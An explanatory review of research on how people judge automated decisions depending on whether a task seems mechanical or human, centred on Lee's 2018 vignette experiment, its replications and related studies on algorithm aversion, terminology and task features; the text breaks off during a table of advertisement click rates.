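# Mechanical and Human Tasks: How the Type of Task Affects Public Acceptance of Automated Decisions

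## What the distinction means and where it came from

An automated decision system is software that makes all or a substantial part of a decision about people, using data and rules or a learned model. In a factory, such a system might assign workers to check particular machine parts, based on records of how often each part has worn out or broken down. In a call centre, it might grade staff by analysing what they say to customers and their tone. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) modelled both cases on systems that some workplaces already had and presented them to members of the public in an experiment.

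People tend to accept the factory system about as readily as a human manager who does the same job, but they tend to object to the call centre system. Both systems process data and decide something about an employee's working day. The usual explanation for the different reactions is that the two tasks seem to people to be different in kind.

Lee calls the two kinds of task "mechanical" and "human". A mechanical task is one that people think mainly requires processing quantitative data by objective measures. Someone could write down the steps and feed in the numbers, or people suppose so. A human task is one that people think requires intuition, subjective judgment, emotional ability or social understanding. "Mechanical" here does not refer to manual labour. Drawing up a café's shifts from the predicted number of customers is a mechanical task. In the factory, the task at issue is using breakdown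 records to decide who checks which part, not the checking itself.

### Tacit knowledge and routine work

The idea that people cannot write down everything they know how to do is older than the research on automated decisions. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was a driver's skill, which schooling in the theory of the motor car cannot replace. This kind of knowledge is called tacit, while explicit knowledge is the kind that one person can state and hand to another, like a recipe or a tax table. Lee took the contrast from cognitive psychology, particularly from a 1989 article by Arthur Reber, who studied how people pick up rules that they cannot state. Because people acquire tacit knowledge through practice, it long seemed impossible to program into a computer.

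Economists turned this into a way of sorting work. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) looked at tasks instead of whole jobs to explain why demand for college-educated workers rose as computers spread. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to put them into code.

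The model for this was the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. On this account, computers also carry out stored instructions exactly, but much faster, and they work on symbols. Autor and colleagues then combined the division between routine and non-routine tasks with a second one, between manual tasks and tasks of thinking and communicating.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
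|---|---|---|
| Thinking and communicating | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others |
| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Janitorial work, truck driving |

Manual work can be non-routine, as a janitor's is, and routine work such as bookkeeping can involve no manual labour. The mechanical tasks in research on public attitudes mostly resemble bookkeeping. The economists expected computers to replace people in routine work, whether manual or not, and to make people more productive in the non-routine work of thinking and communicating. American data from 1960 to 1998 supported this prediction. From the 1970s, labour moved away from routine tasks, and it moved most in the industries that computerised fastest.

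In 2003, Autor and colleagues listed driving a car through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as tasks that machines could not do, because programmers had no rules for them. Software now does both. Programmers built systems that extract patterns from large numbers of examples, without finding the missing rules. Autor and colleagues mentioned this technique only in a footnote, since it had played little part in computerisation up to then. In another footnote, which has held up better, they pointed out that cash machines had taken over much of a bank teller's work without being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation, which shows that a machine can take over a task without doing it the way a person would.

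The distinction between mechanical and human tasks is based on what people believe machines can do, and those beliefs may not change when machines' actual abilities do. Lee expected the list of "human" tasks to change, as it had when computers became able to recognise speech, but expected the distinction to keep shaping opinion for as long as people still outperform machines at something. Beliefs can also be wrong from the start, as they seem to have been for one large family of tasks.

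### Aversion and appreciation

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges with forecasts by statistical formulas. The formulas did better, even though the studies covered outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, which seem to call for experienced judgment. A pooled analysis of 136 studies, published in 2000, found that formulas had an average advantage of about 10%. Clinical psychologists reacted to Meehl's conclusions with hostility and disbelief. Similar stories about sceptical experts circulated for decades before anyone systematically tested whether and when people distrust such formulas.

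Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies to find out why people avoid algorithms. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done, based on their application data. Before that, some of them watched a statistical model forecast the results of 15 applicants and saw the true result each time. Others made their own 15 forecasts, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. Across the three studies that used this task, human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's. But people who had watched the model, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had seen it forecast better than they did. Algorithm aversion has since become the general name for preferring a human to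 a machine for a task, often even when the machine performs as well or better.

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported a contrasting result in *Algorithm appreciation*. They showed 202 people a photograph of a person and asked them to guess the person's weight. Each participant then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise the guess. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm, and the rest read that it came from other participants. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The researchers found the same preference when participants forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date. They called it algorithm appreciation, which means preferring a machine's advice or decision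 to a human's. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics to predict the dating result, the academics expected, on average, that participants would rely more on advice from people.

Task type seemed to offer a way to reconcile such findings. Lee suggested that earlier experiments had disagreed because they used different tasks. Screening luggage and predicting stock prices seem to call for mechanical skills, while predicting a student's success seems to call for human ones. Chugunova and Sele (2020) came to a similar view in *We and It*, a review of 118 experiments on how people deal with machines. People seemed willing to engage with automated systems where they saw the context as analytical, but reluctant where they saw it as social or moral.

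The two best-known results do not fit this pattern neatly. Predicting romantic attraction is far from a mechanical task, yet people still leaned towards the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues also found aversion to a model in a second task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers, using figures such as population and number of major airports. That task is clearly mechanical, and the model made about half as much error as the participants did.

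Task type is not needed to explain much of the conflict between the two findings. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone the model's record, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. In the 2015 studies, too, people who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster. The two findings are compatible because people start out fairly well disposed to an algorithm, lose confidence when they see it make mistakes, and overrate their own judgment throughout. Task type is meant to explain why people accept one system and object to another when they know equally little about both and have seen neither fail.

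### How researchers measure acceptance

"Acceptance" covers several measurements, the simplest of which is a rating. Lee asked participants how fair a decision was to the worker concerned, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much they trusted the manager or the algorithm to make good decisions of that kind. Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a decision or its procedure to be, regardless of its measured accuracy or bias. The human–machine gap is the rating for a human's decision minus the rating for a machine's. If people rate a manager's decision 6 and the same decision by software 4, the gap is 2.

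Ratings like these usually come from a vignette experiment, in which participants rate a short written scenario whose details the researcher varies at random. One group reads that a manager assigns the machine checks, and another reads the same text with "an algorithm" in place of "a manager". Because participants are assigned to versions at random, a reliable difference between the average ratings must come from that change. The method is quick and cheap and lets researchers compare many tasks.

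It also has weaknesses. Readers judge how someone else is treated from a few lines of text, and their answers have no consequences. They must also imagine the machine for themselves. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define "algorithm", 42% of the answers described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. Someone who pictures an equation may find it natural for an algorithm to schedule maintenance but absurd for it to assess the warmth in a voice. Lee gave readers a definition, in which a computer follows a set of rules, but conceded that it may have made algorithms sound neutral.

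A second measure is how much advice people take. Participants make an estimate, see the advice and estimate again, as in the guessing of weights. Researchers then calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. At the averages of 45% and 30%, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would raise their guess by 9 pounds if the advice came from an algorithm and by 6 if it came from other people. A third measure asks participants to choose between the human and the machine, often with money at stake.

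These measures can disagree, even within one study. After watching the model perform, participants in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues had about equal confidence in the model and the human, but most still bet on the human. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found a disagreement more relevant to task type. Their participants said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, roughly as one would expect, but these preferences had no effect on how much the advice persuaded them. Persuasion depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own first estimate and how confident the adviser was.

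Whether people appear to favour algorithms or humans for a task may often depend on how researchers measure it. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports that people often favour algorithms for quantitative tasks and humans for qualitative ones when they choose between sources or rate their likely accuracy. This pattern often vanishes or even reverses when people revise their own estimates after receiving unsolicited advice. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suggest that a similar difference may explain a contradiction in forecasting research, where some experimenters measured preferences and others measured the use of advice.

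It makes sense that these measures give different results. People can express an attitude in a rating without giving anything up, while a choice makes them give up something, sometimes their own judgment. When people receive advice, they keep decision authority, meaning the final say, and they see a concrete number, which may make them pay less attention to its source. Chugunova and Sele suspect that decision authority explains much of the disagreement between studies, because people welcome a machine's advice but dislike handing over the decision completely, though they say the evidence for this is still thin.

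Advice and choice are irrelevant to the worker in the call centre. A shopper can ignore a recommendation, but, as Lee observes, an employee whose firm has installed a grading system will find the grade very hard to refuse. A fairness rating comes closest to the call centre worker's situation, even if the person giving it has never worked in a call centre.

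## The 2018 experiment on mechanical and human tasks, and its replication

Lee collected her ratings in September 2016 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid jobs. Respondents earned a dollar for a survey that took about six minutes. She excluded 93 of the 321 respondents, most of them for failing attention checks. The remaining 228 all lived in the United States, and their average age was 36.

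Each participant read one of four scenarios, in which either a manager or an algorithm made the decision. For the mechanical tasks, Lee used a factory, where the decision-maker assigns a worker called Chris to check a particular component, and a coffee shop, where the decision-maker plans the shifts and calls Riley in for the afternoon with a few hours' notice. For the human tasks, she used hiring and work evaluation. In the hiring scenario, Alex is one of thousands of applicants to a high-tech company, and the decision-maker chooses people for final interviews based on their résumés and personal statements. In the evaluation scenario, Jayln works in a call centre, and the decision-maker evaluates him from his recorded calls.

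People in the algorithm groups also read that the algorithm decided without human intervention. Lee put the word "computer" in bold so that nobody would picture a person using one. Her experiment therefore compares a manager deciding alone with an algorithm deciding alone, and does not cover managers who consult a program before deciding.

She had checked her labels beforehand in a pilot survey of 21 people, who read the four general policies and rated who would perform each task better on a scale of 1 (the algorithm) to 3 (the human manager), with 2 meaning both equally well. The averages were 1.4 for work assignment, 1.65 for scheduling, 2.5 for hiring and 2.9 for work evaluation, so the labels matched what people expected. But this question measures perceived capability, meaning how well people believe a machine can do a task compared with a human, and not whether they think the task needs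 calculation or intuition. A "human" task in this experiment is therefore one that people expect a human to do better.

### What Lee predicted and what she found

Lee expected people to find algorithms fairer than managers at the human tasks. She reasoned that an algorithm follows the same procedure every time and has no feelings to sway it, while hiring and evaluation leave a manager plenty of room for bias. Assigning checks from breakdown records leaves much less room for bias, so she expected no difference in fairness there. She also predicted that people would trust algorithms as much as managers with mechanical tasks but less with human tasks, because they would doubt that an algorithm could do them. Finally, she expected weaker emotional reactions to algorithms in all four scenarios, since people do not think of an algorithm as intending anything. Earlier research had found that people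 report more pain from an electric shock when they believe someone chose to give it to them.

The table shows average fairness and trust ratings on 7-point scales, and the human–machine gap for each. The last column gives a rough 95% interval for the gap, calculated from Lee's standard errors.

| Task | Measure | Manager | Algorithm | Gap | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work assignment | Fairness | 6.21 | 5.90 | 0.31 | −0.3 to 0.9 |
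| Scheduling | Fairness | 3.96 | 3.61 | 0.35 | −0.6 to 1.3 |
| Hiring | Fairness | 5.78 | 4.20 | 1.58 | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| Work evaluation | Fairness | 6.11 | 3.39 | 2.72 | 2.1 to 3.3 |
| Work assignment | Trust | 5.33 | 5.52 | −0.19 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| Scheduling | Trust | 3.66 | 3.29 | 0.37 | −0.5 to 1.2 |
| Hiring | Trust | 5.37 | 3.55 | 1.82 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Work evaluation | Trust | 5.00 | 2.48 | 2.52 | 1.9 to 3.2 |

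For the human tasks, the fairness results were the opposite of what Lee had predicted. People thought the manager's decision was fairer than the algorithm's, and for work evaluation the gap was 2.72 points on a scale that spans only six. Because Lee did not expect this result, which is the study's best known, she probably did not design the scenarios to produce it, but she also had to explain it afterwards from participants' comments.

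Her prediction about trust held for all four tasks. This is less impressive than it sounds because the trust question was close to the pilot question. People who think a manager would evaluate calls better than an algorithm are unlikely to say they trust the algorithm just as much to make good evaluations. Fairness is different, because a person could consider a machine less accurate but still fair to everyone.

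The prediction about emotion also failed, by Lee's reading. She asked whether the decision would make the worker happy, joyful, proud, disappointed, angry or frustrated, and combined the answers into one score, with higher numbers for more positive feeling. Managers and algorithms scored about the same on the mechanical tasks, but the algorithm scored lower on the human tasks, by 0.80 points for hiring and 1.16 for evaluation. However, the prediction was about how strong the feelings are, and this score measures whether they are good or bad. Someone who expects Alex to feel nothing would score 4. The algorithm's average was closer to 4 than the manager's for hiring (3.75 against 4.55), but further from it for evaluation (3.23 against 4.39). It would be safer to say that people expected workers to feel worse about algorithms on human tasks, and to leave open whether they expected stronger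 feelings.

### The reasons people gave

Lee asked participants to explain each rating, and their explanations differed even where managers and algorithms scored alike. People who read about a manager assigning maintenance work mostly cited his authority. They said that he was presumably qualified because he held the position, and that Chris had signed up to check machines. People who read about an algorithm wrote that it followed rules, treated all employees the same way and had no bias. Some of these reasons are easier to undermine than others. Evidence that the algorithm was biased would undermine the main reason for thinking it fair, but it is less obvious what would undermine a manager's right to assign work.

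Participants also held the algorithm to a stricter standard. In the factory scenario, several withheld full trust because programs have glitches or because someone might have programmed a bias into this one. Nobody who read about the manager mentioned that he might make a mistake. In the coffee shop scenario, half of the participants distrusted the manager because they thought it unfair to call Riley in at the last minute, but the other half assumed that the manager had weighed the interests of the business and the staff and had no better option. Hardly anyone assumed that the algorithm had taken Riley's interests into account. Some pointed out that, as far as they knew, it didn't consider how far Riley had to travel, what he had planned for the day or how much he had already worked that week.

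Participants were split on the hiring algorithm. About half thought its decision unfair, mostly because they believed an algorithm would lack intuition, search for keywords or miss qualities that can't be put into numbers, such as the right personality for the job. The other half thought the decision fair or somewhat fair. They said that no human could get through thousands of applications in a reasonable time, or that the company was entitled to choose its method, and a couple expected less favouritism. The average rating of 4.2, close to the middle of the scale, does not show this disagreement. Lee's failed prediction had rested on the argument that a carefully designed algorithm could keep prejudice about race or gender out of hiring. A few participants made the same argument, but too few to shift the average.

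Participants disagreed much less about work evaluation. Most thought an algorithm could not judge tone of voice or a conversation between two people, and they worried that a few errors or a couple of bad days would lower a good employee's rating. Even those who called the algorithm fair because it applied rules without bias conceded that it had limits. One said it might misread an employee joking with a customer.

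When asked about feelings, several people raised a different objection, that having a machine evaluate a person was disrespectful, which had little to do with accuracy. One wrote that Alex "would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine." Others said he would be frustrated that no human would look at his application. By contrast, two participants imagined Chris taking pride in a manager trusting him with the maintenance job, though many others thought he wouldn't feel much about it. With the algorithm, some expected Chris to feel watched, and others expected it to make his work less stressful.

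These comments suggest why people objected, but they don't prove it. People often give reasons for a judgment that they reached in some other way, so a participant could have written "it has no intuition" even if that wasn't what led to the low rating. Lee also reports the comments by theme, mostly with words like "most" and "some", so it is hard to tell how much more common one objection was than another.

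### No detectable gap is not the same as no gap

Lee detected no difference in how fair and trustworthy people found algorithmic and human decisions on mechanical tasks. She concludes that people saw the two as equal on both measures, but her groups were too small to detect a modest difference.

The 228 participants were spread over eight versions of the survey, which makes about 28 per version. With so few people, an average is imprecise, and the standard error measures how imprecise. For the fairness of work assignment it was 0.22 for the manager and 0.20 for the algorithm. The standard error of the gap between them follows from the usual formula for two separate groups:

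standard error of the gap = √(0.22² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.30

The observed gap is 0.31, and a rough 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side gives 0.31 ± 0.58, or about −0.3 to 0.9. The results are compatible with a slight preference for the algorithm, no preference, or a preference for the manager of almost a full point. The interval for scheduling is even wider because participants disagreed more. Its upper end is about 1.3 points, nearly as large as the gap Lee found for hiring.

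To show that two ratings are equal, a researcher has to decide what gap is too small to matter and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. If the limit is half a point, all four intervals for the mechanical tasks include larger gaps, so none of them shows that the ratings are equal. The interval for trust in work assignment exceeds the limit only in the algorithm's favor.

The claim that task type matters requires only that the fairness gap be larger for human tasks than for mechanical ones, not that the mechanical gap be zero. The average gap was 0.33 points across the two mechanical tasks and 2.15 across the two human tasks, a difference of 1.82 points with a rough 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.5. Even the closest human and mechanical tasks, hiring and scheduling, differ by 1.23 points, although the interval only just excludes zero. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that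 these four tasks produced different gaps, but weak evidence that the gap for mechanical tasks is zero.

### Acceptance also depends on the decision itself

An algorithm can score close to a human manager and still score low. Participants rated algorithmic scheduling at 3.61 for fairness, below the middle of the scale, and algorithmic hiring at 4.20. They also trusted the scheduling algorithm slightly less than the hiring algorithm. Both results are the reverse of what we would expect if people accepted machines for mechanical tasks and rejected them for human ones. Even the human manager in the coffee shop, at 3.96, scored lower for fairness than the algorithm that sorted job applications.

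The explanation is Riley's short notice. Most people who read this scenario wrote about it, whether a manager or a machine had made the decision. No other scenario has such an obviously bad outcome: Chris does his ordinary work, Alex is still being considered, and nobody learns what Jayln's evaluation was. Task type predicted how much worse people rated a machine than a manager, but not their overall rating of the machine, which also depended on how the decision affected the worker.

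This also makes scheduling weaker evidence about mechanical tasks. If readers were mainly annoyed about the notice period, we can learn little from their ratings about whether they minded a machine planning the shifts. Work assignment is then the only clear case of a mechanical task that people were happy to give to an algorithm, with an average fairness rating of 5.90.

The four scenarios also differ in more than the skills they require, a problem that more participants would not solve. Both human tasks involve judging a person (Alex as an engineer and Jayln as an employee), while both mechanical tasks involve distributing work. People may therefore object to machines using intuition badly, or to being judged by machines, whatever skills the judging takes. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and participants' comments support both. The mechanical tasks also use breakdown records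 and customer numbers, while the human ones use personal statements and voices. Lee acknowledges that she could not fully control the characteristics of her tasks, because she took them from real workplaces.

A better test would separate the skill a task requires from whether the task involves judging people. Ranking warehouse packers by parcels per hour judges them, but it takes only arithmetic. Deciding which nurses can get through a night shift together is a way of distributing work, but it requires understanding people. If the gap depends on the skill, people should accept a machine for ranking the packers and resist one for pairing the nurses. If it depends on being judged, they should do the opposite.

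Lee notes other limitations, including that participants gave their judgments at a single point in time and that Mechanical Turk workers tend to be young and liberal, which may make them more open to algorithms than the general public. She also mentions a laboratory study she ran with Su Baykal, in which people thought an algorithm's division of a real task was less fair than one made by humans. She calls for studies of workers who are actually subject to such systems.

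### The same scenarios under six names

Langer and colleagues (2022), in *It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, repeated the experiment with 622 participants, nearly three times as many as in the original. Most were from the United Kingdom. The replication used two of the four original scenarios, work assignment and work evaluation.

Langer and colleagues also varied the machine's name, whereas Lee had called it "an algorithm" throughout. Journalists, policy-makers and researchers call such systems algorithms, artificial intelligence or computer programs, among other names, often interchangeably. Langer and colleagues suspected that the name affects people's answers, and that some studies may fail to replicate for that reason alone. In a first study, they had found that the name changes how people perceive a system, for instance how complex they think it is. In the second,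 they gave the machine one of six names and compared each with a human manager.

For work evaluation, people in the replication again rated the machine below the manager for both fairness and trust. This is the firmest finding in this line of research so far, because a different team found it again in another country and it held for every name they gave the machine, not only "algorithm".

For work assignment, the fairness result replicated, as there was again no significant difference between the machine and the manager. The trust result replicated less well. Under four of the six names, people trusted the machine less than the manager, whereas in Lee's study they had trusted the algorithm very slightly more. Most likely, people have a small preference for the manager even on a mechanical task, which a study of Lee's size would often miss. Her main contrast would still hold, because the preference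 is much larger for work evaluation.

Langer and colleagues find that terminology affects trust, but counting significant results is a poor way to judge which names matter and by how much. When six small gaps are tested separately, some will reach statistical significance and some will fall just short, even if the true gaps are all about the same. The results therefore don't show that two of the names are safe and four are harmful.

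Using only work assignment and work evaluation also has drawbacks. In Lee's pilot, people thought work assignment was the task most suited to an algorithm and work evaluation the least, so this pair is the most likely to show a contrast. Repeating the two tasks confirms that the contrast is real but does not extend the finding to the tasks in between. It also carries over the problem that one task distributes work while the other judges a person.

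### How much the name matters

In *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) directly compared names for automated systems in two experiments. They used one objective task, predicting stock prices, and one subjective task, measuring romantic attraction. They first asked 115 people whether they would prefer advice from a human or from a system with one of several names. They then randomly assigned 568 people to a name and a task, and measured both their preference and the weight they gave to the advice. In both tasks, people preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and followed its advice more.

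The effects of the name and the task therefore seem to be separate. A less popular name lowers people's opinion of the machine by a similar amount whether the task is objective or subjective, so it should change the size of the human–machine gap without removing the difference between tasks. That fits the British results, where evaluation fared badly under all six names. It also suggests that Lee's use of the word "algorithm" may have helped the machine's ratings. People might respond less favourably to an employer who announced that a chatbot would assign maintenance work than they did to the algorithm in Lee's factory scenario, though Chacon and colleagues studied advice that people could ignore.

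*From AI to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie and colleagues, 2024) found that, overall, people were no more likely to trust AI systems described in human-like language. The study showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious systems. Some descriptions used human-like language, for example by presenting the system as something that thinks, acts or communicates, and others avoided it. A system's name may matter more than the rest of its description, perhaps because a name like "chatbot" reminds people of a particular product they have used and found disappointing, but none of these studies tests that explanation.

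A difference of a few tenths of a point between studies could come from the name alone. The name could therefore explain the gaps of about 0.3 points for the mechanical tasks, but the gap of 2.72 points for work evaluation is far too large.

### A German study with a different result

The most serious challenge to Lee's pattern is a German study, Pomrehn and Wehner's *Employee Affective Reactions to Algorithmic Management* (2025). Pomrehn and Wehner adapted her work assignment and work evaluation scenarios and added one in which the decision-maker chooses who receives training. They classed both training and evaluation as human tasks. Their 354 participants were all employed and averaged 45 years old, which makes them a better match for the people such systems affect than Lee's crowd workers.

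Pomrehn and Wehner used five-point scales to ask about privacy concerns, how creepy the situation felt, and "opportunity to perform", meaning the chance to show what one knows and can do. They did not ask about trust or fairness, but they used opportunity to perform as an indirect sign of fairness because earlier research had found that people who feel they have this chance tend to consider a procedure fair.

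On opportunity to perform, the order of the tasks was almost the reverse of Lee's. Their regression results imply that the manager's advantage over the algorithm was 1.24 points for work assignment (the supposedly mechanical task), 0.79 for evaluation and 0.30 for training. People found the algorithm creepier than the manager by about the same amount in all three scenarios, which also differs from Lee's pattern. Privacy concerns were no higher with the algorithm than with the manager.

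Pomrehn and Wehner offer several explanations. German employees may see assigning work as part of their relationship with a supervisor, and so as a more human task than Americans do. Few German organisations use AI to assign work, while online courses may have made its use in training familiar. ChatGPT was also released between the two studies and changed what people know about AI. Pomrehn and Wehner tested none of these explanations, though all are plausible. In particular, they did not ask participants which skills they thought each task required, so nobody knows whether these employees saw work assignment as mechanical.

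The change of measure probably explains much of the discrepancy. A person can think it fair for a program to assign maintenance jobs and still feel that a program will never notice how good they are at them. Lee's participants said something similar when they imagined Chris taking pride in his manager's confidence. On that reading, the German study is consistent with her fairness ratings, and it shows that a task can seem mechanical when people judge fairness and still involve something that employees want from a human.

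The replication also gave half of its participants a fuller description, which listed the information behind the decision, such as speech rate, voice intensity and body movements. This detail lowered the manager's rating on opportunity to perform by about half a point but made no noticeable difference to the algorithm's. Lee's original scenarios included very little about how the manager reached a decision, and her participants assumed that he had experience and good judgment. Some of the manager's lead in such experiments may come from what readers imagine about him, and it may shrink when they learn that he measures the same things as the algorithm.

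In the German results, discomfort with the task can also be measured separately from discomfort with the machine. When a manager made the decision, people still found evaluation 1.43 points creepier than work assignment, and training 1.21 points creepier. Replacing the manager with an algorithm for work assignment added only 0.45 points. Much of the unease people express about a system that grades employees may therefore be about the grading, and putting a manager back in charge would not remove that part.

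## What makes people see a task as mechanical or human

Lee's definition of a human task combines several features that can occur separately. Evaluating a call centre worker is partly a matter of opinion, involves weighing many things at once, and takes some feeling for other people. Assigning maintenance checks from breakdown records requires much less of all three. Her ratings cannot show which of these people respond to, but other researchers have each focused on one.

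Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, sort tasks by how objective they seem. An objective task involves measurable facts, while a subjective task is open to interpretation and depends more on opinion or intuition. Waytz and Norton (2014), in *Botsourcing and Outsourcing*, distinguish jobs that call for thinking from jobs that call for feeling. Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, looks at how complex a decision is.

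These distinctions can classify the same task differently. Weather forecasting is objective, because people can check the forecast the next day, but it is very complex. Choosing a film is subjective but simple. Telling a patient the result of a blood test takes no interpretation and hardly any calculation, but most patients would want some sympathy from whoever does it. Recognising a face has a right answer, but people do it by intuition and cannot say how.

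Researchers often compare tasks that differ in all these ways at once. Nagtegaal asked 109 Dutch and 126 British public employees about the procedural justice of a simple decision, reimbursing an employee's travel costs, and a complex one, evaluating an employee's performance. Procedural justice means how fair people consider the process behind a decision, whether or not they like the outcome. Employees thought the process was fairer when an algorithm made the simple decision and when a manager was involved in the complex one.

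The result for travel costs goes further than Lee's, since she detected no gap on mechanical tasks and here employees rated the machine more favourably than managers. Université Laval's *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, a French-language summary of the research, gives their reasons. They saw managers as subjective and biased when deciding travel costs, but thought managers could use emotional intelligence when evaluating performance. This makes sense if a rule already fixes the right amount for a train journey, because a manager's judgment then adds little and may introduce favouritism.

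But complexity may not explain the difference. Handling a travel claim is also more objective than evaluating performance, involves less emotion and doesn't require judging anyone's worth as an employee. As Université Laval notes, Nagtegaal did not separate technical from normative complexity. Roughly, a decision is technically complex if the answer is hard to work out, as in weather forecasting, and normatively complex if people disagree about what should count. Deciding whether a slow but kind adviser is better than a quick but curt one is only normatively complex. All the participants did office or customer service work, so teachers, nurses or police officers might answer differently.

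These employees objected to letting an algorithm replace the manager in a performance evaluation, but not to involving one. Nagtegaal found that adding an algorithm to a manager's complex decision could even make it seem fairer.

### Thirteen tasks in order

A longer list of tasks makes it easier to see which features matter. Before repeating Lee's scenarios, Langer and colleagues asked 397 people, most of them British, how well a system could do thirteen tasks compared with a human. A rating of 1 meant worse than a human, 3 as good and 5 better. Each participant read one of ten names for the system, such as "computer" or "robot", but the name did not significantly affect these ratings. The averages below are for a system called "artificial intelligence" and are sums of estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

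| Task | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Predicting the weather | 3.78 |
| Identifying faces | 3.67 |
| Making work schedules | 3.67 |
| Predicting the spread of infectious diseases | 3.61 |
| Assessing dangerous situations while driving | 3.24 |
| Evaluating X-rays and MRI scans | 3.13 |
| Making shopping recommendations | 3.01 |
| Evaluating job applicants' documents | 2.66 |
| Making medical diagnoses | 2.60 |
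| Predicting whether offenders will reoffend | 2.55 |
| Recommending medical therapies | 2.46 |
| Evaluating job interviews | 2.06 |
| Diagnosing mental illness | 1.94 |

Gaps of less than about 0.12 could easily be due to chance, so the order of neighbouring tasks means little. But the top and bottom tasks are 1.84 points apart on a scale that spans only four.

Castelo and colleagues report that consumers trust algorithms less when the stakes are higher, but Langer and colleagues conclude that stakes are clearly not the only thing that matters. The tasks at the bottom of the list seem to fit the idea that people want a human when a mistake would be serious. However, predicting the spread of infectious diseases is near the top, and participants gave these ratings during the COVID-19 pandemic, when few of them can have thought the task unimportant. Shopping recommendations are probably the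 least consequential task on the list, yet they rank below reading X-rays.

Some tasks have similar stakes but very different ratings. Evaluating documents and evaluating interviews both help decide who gets a job, yet their ratings differ by 0.60 points. In medicine, the rating falls from 3.13 for reading scans to 2.60 for diagnosis in general and 1.94 for diagnosing mental illness. People seem to trust a machine less when the evidence is a conversation than when it is a document or an image.

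Whether a task is about one person also seems to matter. Predicting an epidemic and predicting whether an offender will commit another crime are both serious forecasts from past records, but their ratings are more than a point apart. An epidemic forecast is about a population, while a forecast about an offender may affect how a court treats that person. People may feel that individuals do not follow a formula the way populations do.

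Participants thought machines were better than people at identifying faces, although by Lee's definition this should be a human task, because people do it by intuition. Polanyi even used it as an example of tacit knowledge. Shopping recommendations depend on taste, yet participants thought machines were about as good as humans at making them. In 2019, Logg and colleagues listed OkCupid, Pandora and Netflix as services that people already used in place of matchmakers, DJs and film critics.

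Familiarity probably explains part of why people see a task as mechanical or human. Castelo and colleagues found that people rely more on algorithms for tasks they have already used them for, and many people have seen a phone recognise a face or a website suggest a film. If familiarity does have this effect, a task can stop seeming human even when the people who do it use just as much intuition as before.

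### Describing the same task differently

To rule out other differences between tasks, researchers can keep the task the same and change only its description.

Waytz and Norton used this method to study "botsourcing", their term for replacing human workers with robots. They started from earlier research suggesting that people see both thinking and feeling as essential to being human, but feeling as more distinctively human. Their participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, where some jobs call for analysis and others for emotional reactions. In the first experiment, 103 workers rated how comfortable they would be with robots taking over each kind of task. The averages on a 7-point scale were 3.17 for thinking tasks and 2.57 for feeling tasks. In the second, 266 workers each read about only one kind of task, and the averages were 2.39 for thinking and 1.75 for feeling.

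All four averages are below the middle of the scale, so these workers were not happy to lose even the thinking tasks. Their own income was at risk, which puts them in a different position from someone judging how fair a decision is to Chris or Jayln.

In their third experiment, Waytz and Norton asked 54 people about six jobs: heart surgeon, maths teacher, computer programmer, accountant, reference librarian and translator. One group read descriptions that stressed the emotional side of three jobs and the analytical side of the other three, and a second group read the reverse. The surgeon's description, for example, stressed either compassion for patients or technical skill and precision. Comfort with robots doing the job averaged 4.01 when the description stressed its analytical side and 3.34 when it stressed its emotional side.

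Participants also rated how much thought and feeling each job required. The emotional descriptions raised the rating for feeling from 3.99 to 4.73, but lowered the rating for thought only from 6.22 to 6.04. Resistance to automation therefore seems to come from how much feeling a job requires, not from how little calculation it involves. A job can be both highly analytical and highly emotional, although the terms "mechanical" and "human" might suggest that these are opposites.

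Castelo and colleagues took a similar approach to objectivity. They ran four online experiments with over 1,400 participants and two field studies that reached over 56,000 people. One field study used online advertisements for dating advice and financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. The table shows the percentage of people who clicked.

| Advice | From a human | From an algorithm |
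|---|---|---|
| Dating | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 1.8% | 1.6% |

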